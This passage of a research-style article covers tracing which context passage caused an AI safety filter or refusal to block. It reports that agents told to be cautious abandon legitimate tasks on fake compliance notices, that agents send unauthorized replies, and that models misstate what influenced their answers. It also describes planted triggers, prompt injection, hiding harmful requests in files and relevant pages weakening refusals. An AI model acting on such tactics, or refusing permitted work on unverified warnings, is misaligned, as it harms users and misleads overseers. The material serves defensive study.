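*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) comes closest to connecting taint tracking with a filter. Taint tracking selects the private records that might have influenced an outgoing message. A checker then reads the message and those records and returns SAFE or BLOCKED. Having the records lets it catch a paraphrase of a secret. To explain a block, the system would also have to save the list of records with the verdict.

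### Possible influence

A taint label shows that a source could have influenced a result, not that it did or that the result would have been different without it. Similarly, *From Agent Traces to Trust* treats a recorded path from a document to a claim as only a "candidate" link until someone establishes that the document supports the claim.

Even a list of possible influences would have helped with the test string on Tom's talk page. If the old page was still in the agent's context after its maintainer removed the Wikipedia task, a list of sources for each failed session would have included that page.

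A source's absence from the list can be stronger evidence than its presence, but only if the tracker covers every route by which a source can influence the output. Lost memory labels, handovers between agents and skipped steps in a program can all hide a real influence. In the disinfectant example, a complete tracker could rule out page C. Somebody would still have to remove page A, page B and the user's request in turn, rerunning the filter each time, to find out which caused the block.

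## How can one tell which passage caused a block?

The most direct way is to remove one passage, run the filter again, and see whether it still blocks. Taint tracking can narrow down which passages to test. The reviewer also needs the saved context and the version of the filter that produced the block, since a newer version may score the same text differently.

### Necessary and sufficient text

Let N be the set of all n segments in the blocked context, and let v(S) be the filter's score when it reads only the segments in the set S. Suppose the filter blocks at 0.80 or above. A segment i is *necessary* if the block disappears without it:

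v(N) ≥ 0.80 and v(N \ {i}) < 0.80

A segment is *sufficient* if the filter blocks it on its own:

v({i}) ≥ 0.80

These tests give yes-or-no answers. The leave-one-out score measures how far the score falls when one segment is missing:

LOO(i) = v(N) − v(N \ {i})

The Shapley value takes more work. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised it in the 1950s to divide a group's earnings among its members. To apply it here, imagine building up the context one segment at a time and noting how much the score rises when segment i goes in. The Shapley value is the average rise over every possible order:

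φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S that leaves out i. With only two segments, A and B, it reduces to

φ(A) = ½ [v({A}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({A, B}) − v({B})]

If an empty context scores zero, the Shapley values of all the segments add up to the score of the full context.

### Three worked cases

All the scores below are invented, and an empty context scores zero.

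| Texts | Score of each alone | Score together | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's request / planted passage | 0.05 / 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.02 / 0.86 | 0.035 / 0.875 |
| User's request / document | 0.20 / 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.39 / 0.74 | 0.295 / 0.645 |
| Planted passage / second planted passage | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.02 / 0.02 | 0.46 / 0.46 |

In the first row, the request alone scores 0.05, so the planted passage was necessary for the block. The passage alone scores 0.89, so it was also sufficient, and the user's wording made almost no difference. The passage therefore caused the block, but the test can't determine who put it there or whether the user knew about it.

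In the second row, neither text reaches 0.80 alone, so both were necessary. The leave-one-out scores add up to 1.13, more than the full score of 0.94, because the two texts together score 0.19 more than the sum of their separate scores, and leave-one-out counts that extra 0.19 for both of them. The Shapley calculation splits it equally, which gives 0.20 + 0.095 = 0.295 for the request and 0.55 + 0.095 = 0.645 for the document, but the request's share of the score doesn't measure how much the user is to blame.

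Leave-one-out fails in the third row. Removing either planted passage alone leaves a score of 0.90, so the filter still blocks and each passage appears to have contributed only 0.02. A reviewer who relied on this would clear both passages and might wrongly blame the user. Shapley values avoid this mistake because they also include each passage's effect when the other is absent. Removing both passages in the same rerun would also reveal their effect.

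Testing whether passages are sufficient as well as necessary can flag this problem. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, measure how much of a result survives when only the suspected segments remain, and how much disappears when only those segments are removed. If the suspected segments are enough on their own but removing them changes little, other text can supply the same information. Here, keeping only one planted passage preserves 98% of the score, but removing it lowers the score by only 2%.

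Some newer scores would make the mistake worse. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score that credits a segment only for information that the rest of the context doesn't contain, so that repetition can't make a claim look more important. By design, two exact duplicates both get zero. That makes sense for counting how many independent sources support an answer, but an attacker could exploit it by pasting the same trigger twice.

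People outside the provider often see only whether the filter blocked, not the score, but they can still run these tests by counting a block as 1 and anything else as 0. The Shapley values are then ½ and ½ in both the second and third rows, even though the second block needed both texts and the third needed only one. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) use the game theory terms "unanimity game" for the first pattern, where every member of a set is needed, and "existence game" for the second, where any one member is enough. To tell them apart, a reviewer should keep the result of every rerun as well as the final shares.

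### Testing a filter and testing a refusal

A filter that reads only the input normally gives the same text the same score every time, so one rerun after each change to the text is enough. A model's refusal is harder to test because the model generates each word partly at random, so it may refuse a request and then answer the identical request a minute later.

The reviewer therefore has to know whether the filter or the model stopped the request. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, counted filter blocks and model refusals separately in systems that had both. In three settings that would look identical in an ordinary results table, the filter produced 0%, 41–45% and 99% of the refusals credited to it.

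For a refusal, the reviewer has to compare how often the model refuses with and without the passage. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a suggestion had changed a model's answer by asking the question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer at most once, and as not influential if it did so three or four times. They didn't score cases where it did so twice.

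The same rule could test whether a document caused a refusal, but four runs are too few for a close case. If the model would refuse half the time without the document, the document would count as influential 31% of the time, count as not influential 31% of the time, and go unscored 38% of the time.

More runs reduce the noise. If the model refuses at rate p₁ with the document and p₂ without it, and the reviewer makes r runs of each, the standard error of the difference is

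√[ p₁(1 − p₁)/r + p₂(1 − p₂)/r ]

If the true rates were 80% and 40%, for example, the standard error of the difference would be about 32 percentage points with four runs each and 10 points with 40. The 40-point difference would be barely visible with four runs each but clear with 40.

A provider can avoid much of this sampling by measuring the probability of one fixed response. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) takes the most frequent of 500 responses to a prompt and calculates how likely the model is to produce those exact words as the prompt changes. Each change then needs only one calculation. However, a model can refuse in many ways, so removing a document could make one wording of a refusal less likely without making the model less likely to refuse overall.

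The same difficulty arises again with filters that also read the answer. The score from Anthropic's exchange classifier, for example, depends partly on what the model wrote. If a reviewer removes the pathogen passage from the hospital user's context but keeps the model's partial summary, the score may stay high because the summary still paraphrases the passage. The passage would then seem not to have caused the block. Having the model write a new summary without the passage is a better test, but the reviewer has to repeat it because each summary will differ.

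Even then, the model may have already learned the dangerous material in training. Trinh and colleagues found that existing attribution scores can't distinguish an irrelevant passage from a relevant one whose content the model had already learned. If a user asks how researchers grew a pathogen, the model might still describe the method from its training after the reviewer has removed the document.

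### Counting the reruns

The number of reruns depends mainly on whether the reviewer tests segments one at a time or in combination. The hospital request had five segments, while a request from an agent that has read 60 web pages has at least 60.

| Method | Reruns for n segments | n = 5 | n = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each segment alone | n | 5 | 60 |
| Leave-one-out | n | 5 | 60 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ⁿ | 32 | about 10¹⁸ |
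| Shapley values estimated from 10 random orders | 10n | 50 | 600 |
| Binary search, for each trigger | about log₂ n | 3 | 6 |

For the hospital request, a provider could calculate exact Shapley values with 32 runs of a small classifier, so it has little reason to use a less thorough method. Analyzing a refusal with 40 repeats per combination would take 1,280 runs. Calculating exact values for the agent is not feasible.

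A reviewer can also test whole documents first, then divide only the suspicious ones into paragraphs and then sentences. This leaves fewer pieces to test at each stage. But if the first stage uses leave-one-out, it can miss a passage that appears in two documents, because removing one document leaves the other copy to trigger the filter.

### Shortcuts for long contexts

Researchers developed most of these shortcuts to trace a model's answer rather than a filter's decision. The shortcuts usually measure how likely the model is to give its original answer after the context changes. A provider could measure the filter's score instead.

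*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that deletes many sentences at once. It makes random versions of the context, each missing about half the sentences, and measures the probability of the original answer with each. It then fits a linear model that gives each sentence a weight and predicts the result by adding up the weights of the sentences that remain. The fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero, because an answer usually depends on only a handful of sentences. In one example, 32 reruns were enough for 98 sentences.

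Some of the random versions omit both copies of a duplicated passage, so ContextCite can credit both copies, while leave-one-out credits neither. But when two sentences matter only together, a linear model can represent their effect only as an average.

TracLLM divides the context into groups of passages, estimates a Shapley value for each group, keeps the K groups with the highest values and splits each in half. It repeats this until each group contains one passage. With n passages and e random orders for estimating Shapley values, the number of reruns grows with K × e × log n instead of e × n. Wang, Zou and colleagues prove that, if the Shapley values are exact and K is at least the number of responsible passages, this search finds all of them in a pure unanimity or existence game, though real contexts may fit neither pattern.

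Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptLocate*, use the method closest to rerunning a filter. PromptLocate looks for planted instructions with a detector, a classifier that judges whether text contains them:

1. It divides the text into segments and checks growing stretches from the beginning to find the shortest one that the detector flags.
2. It marks the last segment of that stretch as contaminated and removes it.
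3. It repeats the search on what remains until the detector no longer flags anything.

With binary search, the first step can find the right point among 60 segments in about six checks. PromptLocate also looks for data that belongs to the planted instruction by testing whether a segment makes the later text less predictable to a small language model.

If a provider replaced the detector with a safety filter, this search would find both planted passages. The first alone scores 0.90, so the search would find and remove it, then find the second. But with the request and document that score 0.94 together, the search would find only whichever came second, because that one would push the score over the threshold. In a normal chat, the user's question often follows the attached document, and the search would then identify the user's question as the cause.

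*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs fewer model calls than leave-one-out for very long texts. It turns down the influence of many tokens at once in random combinations and measures how the result changes. These measurements are used to estimate every leave-one-out value to within about ε. The number of model calls grows with √log(1/ε)/ε and doesn't depend on the length of the text. The paper also proves that no method with the same kind of access can do substantially better.

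The guarantee assumes that complex interactions between tokens are weak, and the tests used a small model, Llama-3.2-1B. The method also needs access to the model's internal calculations, so only the provider could use it on a closed filter. Even accurate estimates would miss the two planted passages, because the method estimates leave-one-out values.

### How accurate the tracing is

In *AttnTrace*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) compared most of these methods on the same tests. For one test, they inserted an instruction to give a wrong answer at five places in long documents from the MuSiQue question set. They cut each document into 100-word passages and had each method pick the five most responsible for the model's answer. For another, they placed five false documents among the 50 that a RAG system retrieved for HotpotQA questions. Precision is the share of the five picks that were planted,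 and recall is the share of planted text that the picks covered.

| Method | MuSiQue precision | MuSiQue recall | Seconds | HotpotQA precision | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192 | 0.27 | 27 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4 | 0.77 | 2 |
| Estimated Shapley values | 0.68 | 0.55 | 456 | 0.75 | 146 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 0.60 | 411 | 0.74 | 170 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 404 | 0.80 | 135 |
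| Plain attention | 0.77 | 0.63 | 2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.81 | 22 | 0.95 | 8 |
| Model's own citations | 0.22 | 0.17 | 2 | 0.68 | 1 |

Leave-one-out did very badly because, as in the third worked case, removing one copy left others that still produced the wrong answer. Testing each passage alone did as well as TracLLM on MuSiQue in a hundredth of the time, because each copy could produce the wrong answer by itself. This method would fail when two passages have an effect only in combination. Shapley values scored low partly because the MuSiQue test used only five random orders.

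Cohen-Wang and colleagues got better results for ContextCite in their own tests, where it ranked a planted instruction first more than 95% of the time. Attribution in those tests wasn't split among five copies of the same instruction, which probably explains much of the difference.

AttnTrace uses attention weights, numbers inside a language model that control how much each earlier token contributes to the processing of a later one. Averaging these weights over a whole passage works poorly because a few tokens, such as full stops, hold most of the useful signal, and because passages that favor the same answer divide the attention between them. AttnTrace therefore averages only the five highest-weighted tokens in each passage. It also repeats the measurement on 30 random samples of the context, each with 40% of the passages, so that competing passages appear together less often.

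Wang, Geng and colleagues also tested planted documents that make a model decline to answer. They put three in the context for each question, and the five passages AttnTrace picked always included all three. The attack worked on 56% of questions in one version and 32% in another, and removing the five passages reduced both figures to zero. This is the most relevant result for tracing refusals, but the model's replies cited missing information or correctness, not danger, and AttnTrace traced the model's answer rather than a separate filter's verdict.

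An outsider can sometimes trace a closed model's answer to the text that caused it by running AttnTrace on an open model. With Llama-3.1-8B as the stand-in, AttnTrace found 92% of the planted text behind wrong answers from GPT-5. That worked because the answer being traced was the same for both models. A stand-in for a safety filter might not flag the same text as the original, so the provider's own reruns of its filter would be better evidence.

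PromptLocate did well when an attacker spread one instruction across several documents. Jia and colleagues split an instruction over three consecutive product reviews and placed them among seven genuine ones. A standard detector that checked each review alone missed 69% of the planted reviews, and a version trained on fragments missed 32%. With PromptLocate's search, the fragment-trained version missed 2% and wrongly flagged 1% of the genuine reviews. But the detector looks for instructions, so it would probably miss a false claim such as TabooRAG's invented court order.

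### Filters that highlight words

A filter could avoid some of these reruns by marking the words that led to its decision, but very few do. Islam and Surdeanu (2026) write in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* that they know of no earlier filter with explainability as a core feature. Their filter, LEG, labels a prompt safe or unsafe and highlights the words that support the label.

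To create training examples, Islam and Surdeanu asked GPT-4o-mini why each prompt was safe and, separately, why it was unsafe. They used the answers only if the model agreed with the correct label both times, and then kept the words that appeared in both answers.

To test the highlights, the researchers hid the top-ranked words and ran the filter again. On one set of prompts, hiding three words lowered the filter's F1 score for detecting unsafe text from 86.5 to 40.4. On another, the score fell only from 87.1 to 77.0, which suggests that many verdicts there didn't depend on those three words.

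LEG's highlights also matched the reference labels much better than those of two general-purpose explanation methods. On the first set, the best LEG model scored 79.6, compared with 31.7 for LIME and 45.9 for SHAP. This comparison is weaker evidence about cause, because GPT-4o-mini produced the reference labels. A method could correctly identify the words that influenced a filter and still score badly if GPT-4o-mini had chosen different words. Islam and Surdeanu tested LEG on single prompts, so it isn't clear how well it would pick out one passage in a context with several documents.

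Other recent filters explain their decisions differently. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) returns a policy category, such as cyber-abuse, with a confidence score. The filter in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) can write out a chain of reasoning on request. A category helps a reviewer decide what kind of text to look for, and written reasoning may mention a passage, but neither replaces rerunning the filter without the suspected passage.

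### Asking the model why it refused

A model's own account of a refusal is weak evidence of what caused it. Zhou and colleagues asked eleven leading models whether their answers had relied on a user's suggestion, then removed the suggestion to check. When a suggestion had changed the answer, nine of the models acknowledged it only 1% to 31% of the time. The other two, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.5, acknowledged it 71% and 55% of the time, but they also reported relying on 65% and 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

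Reading the model's reasoning may not show which passage caused a block. Zhou and colleagues trained a model to acknowledge influences in its reasoning. Its reasoning was then right about whether something had influenced it 74% of the time (averaged over influential and non-influential cases), but its final answer was no better than chance. Training the final statement directly on the results of removal tests worked much better, reaching 85% to 90% accuracy on four open models. The questions were factual, so results might differ for refusals.

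An attacker can also influence the model's explanation of a block. Wang, Zou and colleagues found that a planted instruction can make a model cite the wrong passage. A document that triggers a refusal could contain an instruction to blame the user's wording, and a reviewer who relied only on the model's explanation might believe the false account.

Attention weights aren't a reliable substitute for a removal test either. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' experiments, plain attention performed nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. Attention weights can still help one choose which passages to remove first.

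### When removing text misleads

Deleting a passage can change the meaning of the text around it. Suppose a training manual describes a dangerous laboratory error and then explains how to prevent it. If the reviewer deletes the explanation, the filter may score the description higher than before. The explanation then gets a negative leave-one-out score, which correctly shows that it made a block less likely.

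This can also break a binary search, which assumes that once a stretch of text crosses the threshold, it stays above it as more text is added. She et al. found that encyclopedia text often pushes filters toward a "safe" verdict, so a later page could hide an earlier trigger. Checking every stretch takes n runs instead of log n but doesn't depend on this assumption.

The reviewer also has to decide what to put in place of the text they remove. Deleting the user's request tests whether the filter would block the documents with no request at all. Replacing it with "What are the titles of these files?" tests whether the user's particular request mattered. The second test is often more useful, because an assistant never receives the documents without some request. Replacing a document with neutral text of the same length is a useful check, because the length of the context can itself affect the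 model's probabilities, as Wang, Geng and colleagues note. If deletion and replacement give different results, the reviewer shouldn't rely on either alone.

A trigger can also be so spread out that removing any one passage doesn't lift the block. Suppose ten passages each add 0.09 to the score, for a total of 0.90. Removing one leaves 0.81, which the filter still blocks, and each passage alone scores only 0.09, so no passage is necessary or sufficient for the block. Shapley values correctly give each an equal share, but PromptLocate's search would pick only the ninth and tenth, because removing those two lowers the score to 0.72.

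An earlier turn may contain the trigger, or text that the model based on it. In the disinfectant example, the agent had saved a summary of two web pages a week before the block. Deleting page A from the record wouldn't change that summary, so the filter would give the new request the same score and page A would seem irrelevant. The reviewer has to return to the point where the agent read page A, remove the page, and let the agent write a new summary. Because each new summary may differ, the reviewer has to repeat this several times and then compare the results with the original block.

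## Should a filter judge text from a document differently from text the user wrote?

Suppose the reruns show that the pathogen passage in the hospital user's review article caused the block, and that she only asked for a summary. The filter could treat the passage more leniently because she didn't write it, or judge it the same way regardless of its source.

The main argument for leniency toward document text is that it shows less about the user's intent. Someone who asks how to grow a pathogen has shown that they want to know. The hospital user attached a file she hadn't opened, which reveals almost nothing about what she wants. A filter that ignores the difference also lets anyone who can put text in front of an assistant stop it from working, as Tom's maintainer found out.

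Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, state a related requirement as a formula. Let q be the user's request, d the outside data that the agent must read, and J(q, d) the agent's decision. If an attacker adds text δ that doesn't change the correct answer, the decision shouldn't change either:

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

Their examples are review scores and product rankings, but a refusal is also a decision. If an outsider hid a weapons request in the hospital's budget, the correct summary would stay the same, so the assistant should still write it. The formula is less helpful for the review article, because a faithful summary would cover the pathogen passage.

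One argument against leniency is that a summary that spells out a working method is equally dangerous whether the method came from the user or from a scientist. Leniency would also be easy to exploit. A user could write a dangerous request in a file, attach it, type "Answer the question in this file," and later deny having read it.

### Requests hidden in files

Filters already work less well when the typed message looks harmless. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, collected real web pages related to harmful requests and had Meta's Llama Guard 3 read each request together with its page. The filter flagged 86.1% of these pairs. When the researchers replaced the harmful request with a neutral instruction to summarize the page, it flagged 35.0%.

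Part of that drop is correct, because some of the pages warn against the harmful activity and summarizing a warning does no harm. But when the filter read pages with no request, it flagged only 39.4% of those that directly enabled the harmful activity. The test removed the harmful request instead of moving it into a file, so it doesn't measure how often a request hidden in a file would succeed. It does show that this filter relied heavily on what the user typed.

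Harmless documents can make a filter miss a harmful request. In one study, adding Wikipedia extracts changed the filters' verdicts on about 11% of harmful queries, and on average 72% of those changes were from a correct "unsafe" to a wrong "safe".

A provider that relaxed its filter for documents would have to rely more on the model's own refusals, which can weaken when the model reads outside text. Nawal and colleagues gave eight open models harmful requests, with and without a relevant web page that the model fetched through a tool. On a scale from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), the average score rose from 1.80 to 2.66 with the page. Even pages that argued against the activity raised it to 2.25, while the score with irrelevant pages was 1.72. Harmful details in the replies were often absent from the page, so the researchers suggest that a relevant page activates knowledge the model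 already has. The opposing pages had a much smaller effect on GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet.

Access to tools has a similar effect. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) compared how often eight open models refused the same harmful requests in an ordinary chat and when told to act on them with tools. Refusal rates were 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points lower when the models were told to use tools. Part of the drop occurred even when tools were available but the models were told to reply in writing.

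The researchers could still tell from the models' internal activations that the requests were harmful. The models seem to detect the harm but need a stronger signal before they refuse. A filter that reads those activations, like Anthropic's probe, might therefore catch some of what the model lets through, although the study didn't test such a filter. The study left out closed models and switched off reasoning modes where possible, so the size of the drop may differ in current products.

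### False warnings

The source matters more when a passage only claims that something is dangerous. A method for growing a pathogen is hazardous whoever wrote it, but a notice that a file is under a legal hold is a reason to stop only if it's true. TabooRAG exploits this with invented court orders.

*When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, 2026) tests how agents respond to such claims. It uses AgentAbstain, a benchmark of paired tasks in simulated workplaces, where the agent should act in one version of each task and hold back in the other. Xiao took the versions where the agent should act and added a fake compliance notice to text the agent would read, such as a document or a notes field. The official records stayed the same, so the agent should still have finished the task, after checking if necessary.

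Of the 63 pairs he considered, 51 had a text field that could carry the notice to the agent. The other 12 used interfaces that dropped free text, which blocked this attack without relying on the model.

Xiao ran each task with the original system prompt and again with an added instruction to be cautious. The table shows how often an agent completed the normal task but failed the version with the false warning. The last column shows how many normal tasks it completed under each prompt.

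| Model | Original prompt | Told to be cautious | Normal tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% | 98%, then 90% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% | 88%, then 71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% | 96%, then 96% |

Gemini went from best to worst at ignoring the warnings. Its results on normal tasks didn't change, so a developer who tested only those tasks would have missed the problem.

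The fake notice in Xiao's document tests even included a statement that it came from an unauthenticated inbox and that nobody had validated it. In one run, the DeepSeek agent found that the official record listed the file as approved with no restrictions, but it still followed the notice and asked the user to confirm clearance.

These agents were partly following the developer's instructions. The added instruction was to look for any warning, hold or restriction and to stop if they found one, with no condition on who had issued it. A well-meaning developer could easily write something similar and give every outsider a way to stop the agent.

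Other evidence also suggests that general instructions make models more reluctant without making them better judges. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models with system prompts that set different priorities. They separated two quantities, using H for the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and F for the share of safe requests that it refuses:

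d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means the model distinguishes safe requests from unsafe ones more accurately, while a lower c means it refuses more readily. A hypothetical model that refuses 90% of unsafe requests and 10% of safe ones has a d′ of about 2.56 and a c of 0. If a stricter prompt raises those shares to 97% and 25%, d′ is still about 2.56 but c falls to −0.60, so the model catches more unsafe requests only because it refuses more requests of both kinds.

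Gupta and Tanwisuth found that changing the prompt mostly moved c and had smaller, less consistent effects on d′. More detailed instructions also increased refusals without reliably improving the models' judgment. The researchers tested three of the models, all leading commercial ones, on only about 30 requests each.

### Checking where a warning came from

Xiao also tested a more specific instruction. He labeled records by how far their source could be trusted, then told the agents to check any warning from a low-trust source against official records or the content itself. The agent should stop if either confirmed the risk, even though the source was unreliable, and otherwise continue.

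The next table shows how many tasks with a false warning the agents completed under the original prompt, the cautious prompt and the source-checking rules, in that order. There were 15 document-analysis tasks and 16 publishing tasks.

| Model | Document analysis | Publishing |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80%, 27%, 100% | 69%, 19%, 75% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67%, 33%, 73% | 50%, 31%, 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100%, 13%, 100% | 81%, 38%, 75% |

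In document analysis, completion rose from 13–33% with the cautious instruction to 73–100% with the source rules. Most of that gain reversed the drop caused by the cautious instruction. GPT-5.4 completed only one more task than with the original prompt, and Gemini completed no more. In publishing, both models did slightly worse with the source rules than with the original prompt.

Forged labels had little effect in document analysis. When Xiao relabeled the false warning as coming from a verified system, the agents stopped in 0% to 20% of tasks, compared with 0% to 27% when the labels were accurate. Some checked the official record and found that it contradicted the label. When Xiao changed the official record too, the agents stopped in 93% to 100% of tasks, which was then the right decision. In publishing, the forged label had more effect on Gemini, which stopped in 38% of tasks instead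 of 25%.

Rules like these could also make an agent ignore a real danger because the warning came from a low-trust source. Xiao tested this with files that did contain confidential data. In document analysis, DeepSeek leaked data in none of seven tasks with the original prompt and in one with the source rules, while GPT-5.4 leaked none with either. Leaks were more common in publishing. With the source rules, they went from three tasks in seven to two for DeepSeek, from two to three for GPT-5.4, and from four to one for Gemini. These numbers are too small to show whether the rules protect confidential data or endanger it.

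In some tests, the wording of a warning affected whether the model stopped. Xiao described the same legal hold either in alarming language or as plain facts about a court case. In document analysis, DeepSeek stopped in all seven tasks with the alarming version and in none with the plain one, although it should have stopped in both. The wording made no such difference for DeepSeek in the publishing tasks.

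Xiao ran most tasks only once, and GPT-5.4, one of the models tested, judged many of the results. He also supplied the source labels himself, whereas a real application would have to work them out. The study measured whether the agents stopped, so it provides little evidence about how a separate filter would use the same labels.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that no fixed rule can solve this problem completely. An attacker can always invent a fact that would make an action appropriate if it were true. An agent will sometimes reject a true claim if it rejects all such claims, or believe a lie if it accepts them. Their argument is informal and assumes that the agent can't verify the claim. Xiao's agents could often check claims against an official record, so source checks should work best where such records exist.

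### When the user tells an agent to follow a document

Users often want an agent to follow instructions in a document, such as a recipe or installation steps. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) built 60 tasks that an agent can complete only by following helpful instructions from third parties, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. Two filters that look for planted instructions couldn't distinguish the helpful ones from attacks. When there was no attack, an agent using GPT-4o completed 53% of tasks without a filter, 10% with one of these filters and none with the other.

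Under Qu and colleagues' definition, a user who tells an agent to follow a document authorizes the document's instructions only within the scope of the user's request. If a user says "install this program using the attached guide," that authorizes the installation steps, but not a line in the guide that tells the agent to e-mail the user's passwords or explain how to make a weapon.

The same principle helps with requests that users hide in files. If a user types "answer the question in this file," the filter should judge the question as if the user had typed it, because the user asked for the answer. If the user asks only for a summary, the filter should treat the question as material to describe. The filter should therefore give more weight to what the user asked the assistant to do with the text than to whether the text arrived in a file. A user could still send the first request without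 knowing what the file contained, so a block wouldn't prove bad intent.

Agents don't yet reliably respect this difference. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave Llama 3.3 70B thousands of e-mails and a tool for sending replies. It replied more than 97% of the time when the user authorized replies, but also about half the time when the user asked only for a summary. A version trained to resist planted instructions did worse, sending unauthorized replies more than 85% of the time.

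Agents that learn from their users can also stop distinguishing between what the user asks for and what a document tells them to do. In *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), simulated users asked an agent to complete tasks written in files and thanked it afterward. The agent turned this feedback into written notes for later use. After 12 such sessions, the rate at which an agent running on GPT-OSS-120B followed planted instructions without the user's authorization rose from 4.7% to 53.5%. In a test with another model, adding sessions that rewarded the agent for leaving unrequested tasks alone reduced the rate from 35.8% to 5.8%.

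Tracing which text led to an action isn't enough to settle the question, either. *APEX* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay Alice without giving her account number. The agent has to read the number from a tool, so outside text affects the payment even though the user authorized it.

Limits on access can contain the damage when an agent follows an instruction planted in a document. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes a design in which permission to read a document doesn't include permission to change code, so a planted instruction to change the code fails unless someone separately gave the agent that access. These limits protect against harmful actions but wouldn't stop a planted passage from triggering a safety filter.

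### Input and output filters

Knowing where text came from is more useful for an input filter than for an output filter. An input filter checks text that may never affect the answer, such as a weapons request in the middle of a budget. The text's source and the user's instructions help the filter judge whether the text matters. An output filter checks what the user is about to receive, and where the model got a dangerous answer doesn't change the danger.

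*Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared filtering the input, the output or both on 1,250 single-turn conversations, many of them deliberately harmful. With an output filter alone, 85.7% of users' messages got a safe and relevant answer, compared with 47.8% with an input filter alone and 45.8% with both. The output filter alone also let through more harmful answers, for 2.4% of messages, compared with 1.3% with the input filter alone and 1.0% with both. It probably gave more safe and relevant answers because the model already handled many harmful requests safely, so blocking them in advance only prevented useful replies.

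The conversations covered sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm, with no attached documents or biology questions. A provider might reasonably accept more lost answers to prevent one serious biological leak. An agent may also send an e-mail or delete a file before an output filter checks its final answer, so those actions need a separate check.

Instead of blocking a flagged answer, a provider can have a model rewrite it and then run the filter again. When Hu and colleagues tried this, the share of safe and relevant answers rose from 85.7% to 95.0%, and the same 30 harmful answers got through as before. A rewrite could tell the hospital user that the review describes how researchers grew a pathogen, but leave out the method. Some rewrites in sensitive conversations omitted information about where to get help, so a provider would need to check what they remove.

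Hiding the documents from an output filter completely would be risky, because an answer in code can look harmless by itself. A filter could use a document to interpret the answer without letting the document trigger a block on its own, but none of these studies tested that rule.

Developers also need to test each filter in the position where they'll use it. When she and her colleagues added documents, GPT-oss-20B was the second steadiest of five models as an input filter but the least steady as an output filter.

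### What to do with a flagged passage

A provider has several options once a filter flags a passage from a document. The table applies them to the hospital user's request.

| Response | What happens to the user | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Block everything | She gets no summaries | Anyone who can edit one file can stop the work |
| Remove the passage and rerun | She gets three summaries, one of them incomplete | The passage may contain something she needs |
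| Quarantine the file | A separate model without tools reads the review | Later steps may depend on what the file says |
| Ask the user | She chooses whether to leave the passage out | A user who planted the request can approve it |
| Send it to human review | She waits for a decision | It is slow, and a stranger may read her files |
| Block without an account penalty | She gets no summaries, but the block doesn't count against her | A malicious user can keep trying |

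For the hospital user, the best first response is probably to remove the passage and rerun the request. The rerun also tests whether the passage caused the block. The assistant should tell her what it left out, or she might unknowingly take an incomplete summary to her board meeting.

A filter can stop an agent from completing its task by removing too much text. In Li and colleagues' tests, Prompt Guard 2 discarded a tool's entire output whenever it detected a planted instruction. With this filter, an agent running on GPT-4o completed 60% of tasks when there was no attack but only 21% under attack, because the discarded outputs also contained information it needed. Without the filter, it completed about 55% under attack. Removing only the planted instruction would keep more of the needed information, but the system first has to find that instruction.

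Quarantine can be even more restrictive. CaMeL, which keeps outside text away from the model that plans the task, completed none of the AgentDyn tasks with any of the four models tested. It fixes its plan in advance, but these tasks require the agent to change the plan based on what it reads. Quarantine suits the hospital request better, because nothing in the files changes what the assistant has to do next.

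Asking the user works only if she can tell from the question what she is deciding. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a generic request to "continue" hides the decision. A more useful question would be, "Page 14 of the review describes how to grow a pathogen. Should I leave that page out?" The user's consent can settle whether to skip a page, but it shouldn't be enough to release a dangerous method. Frequent questions also slow an agent down. Li and colleagues' agents asked for confirmation so often that the researchers had to tell them not to.

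A provider can use any of these responses without penalizing the account. It could record the block as unexplained and investigate if the same account keeps submitting similar files. A virologist might repeatedly submit such files for legitimate work, so the provider should look at them before imposing a penalty.

### Who should set the limits?

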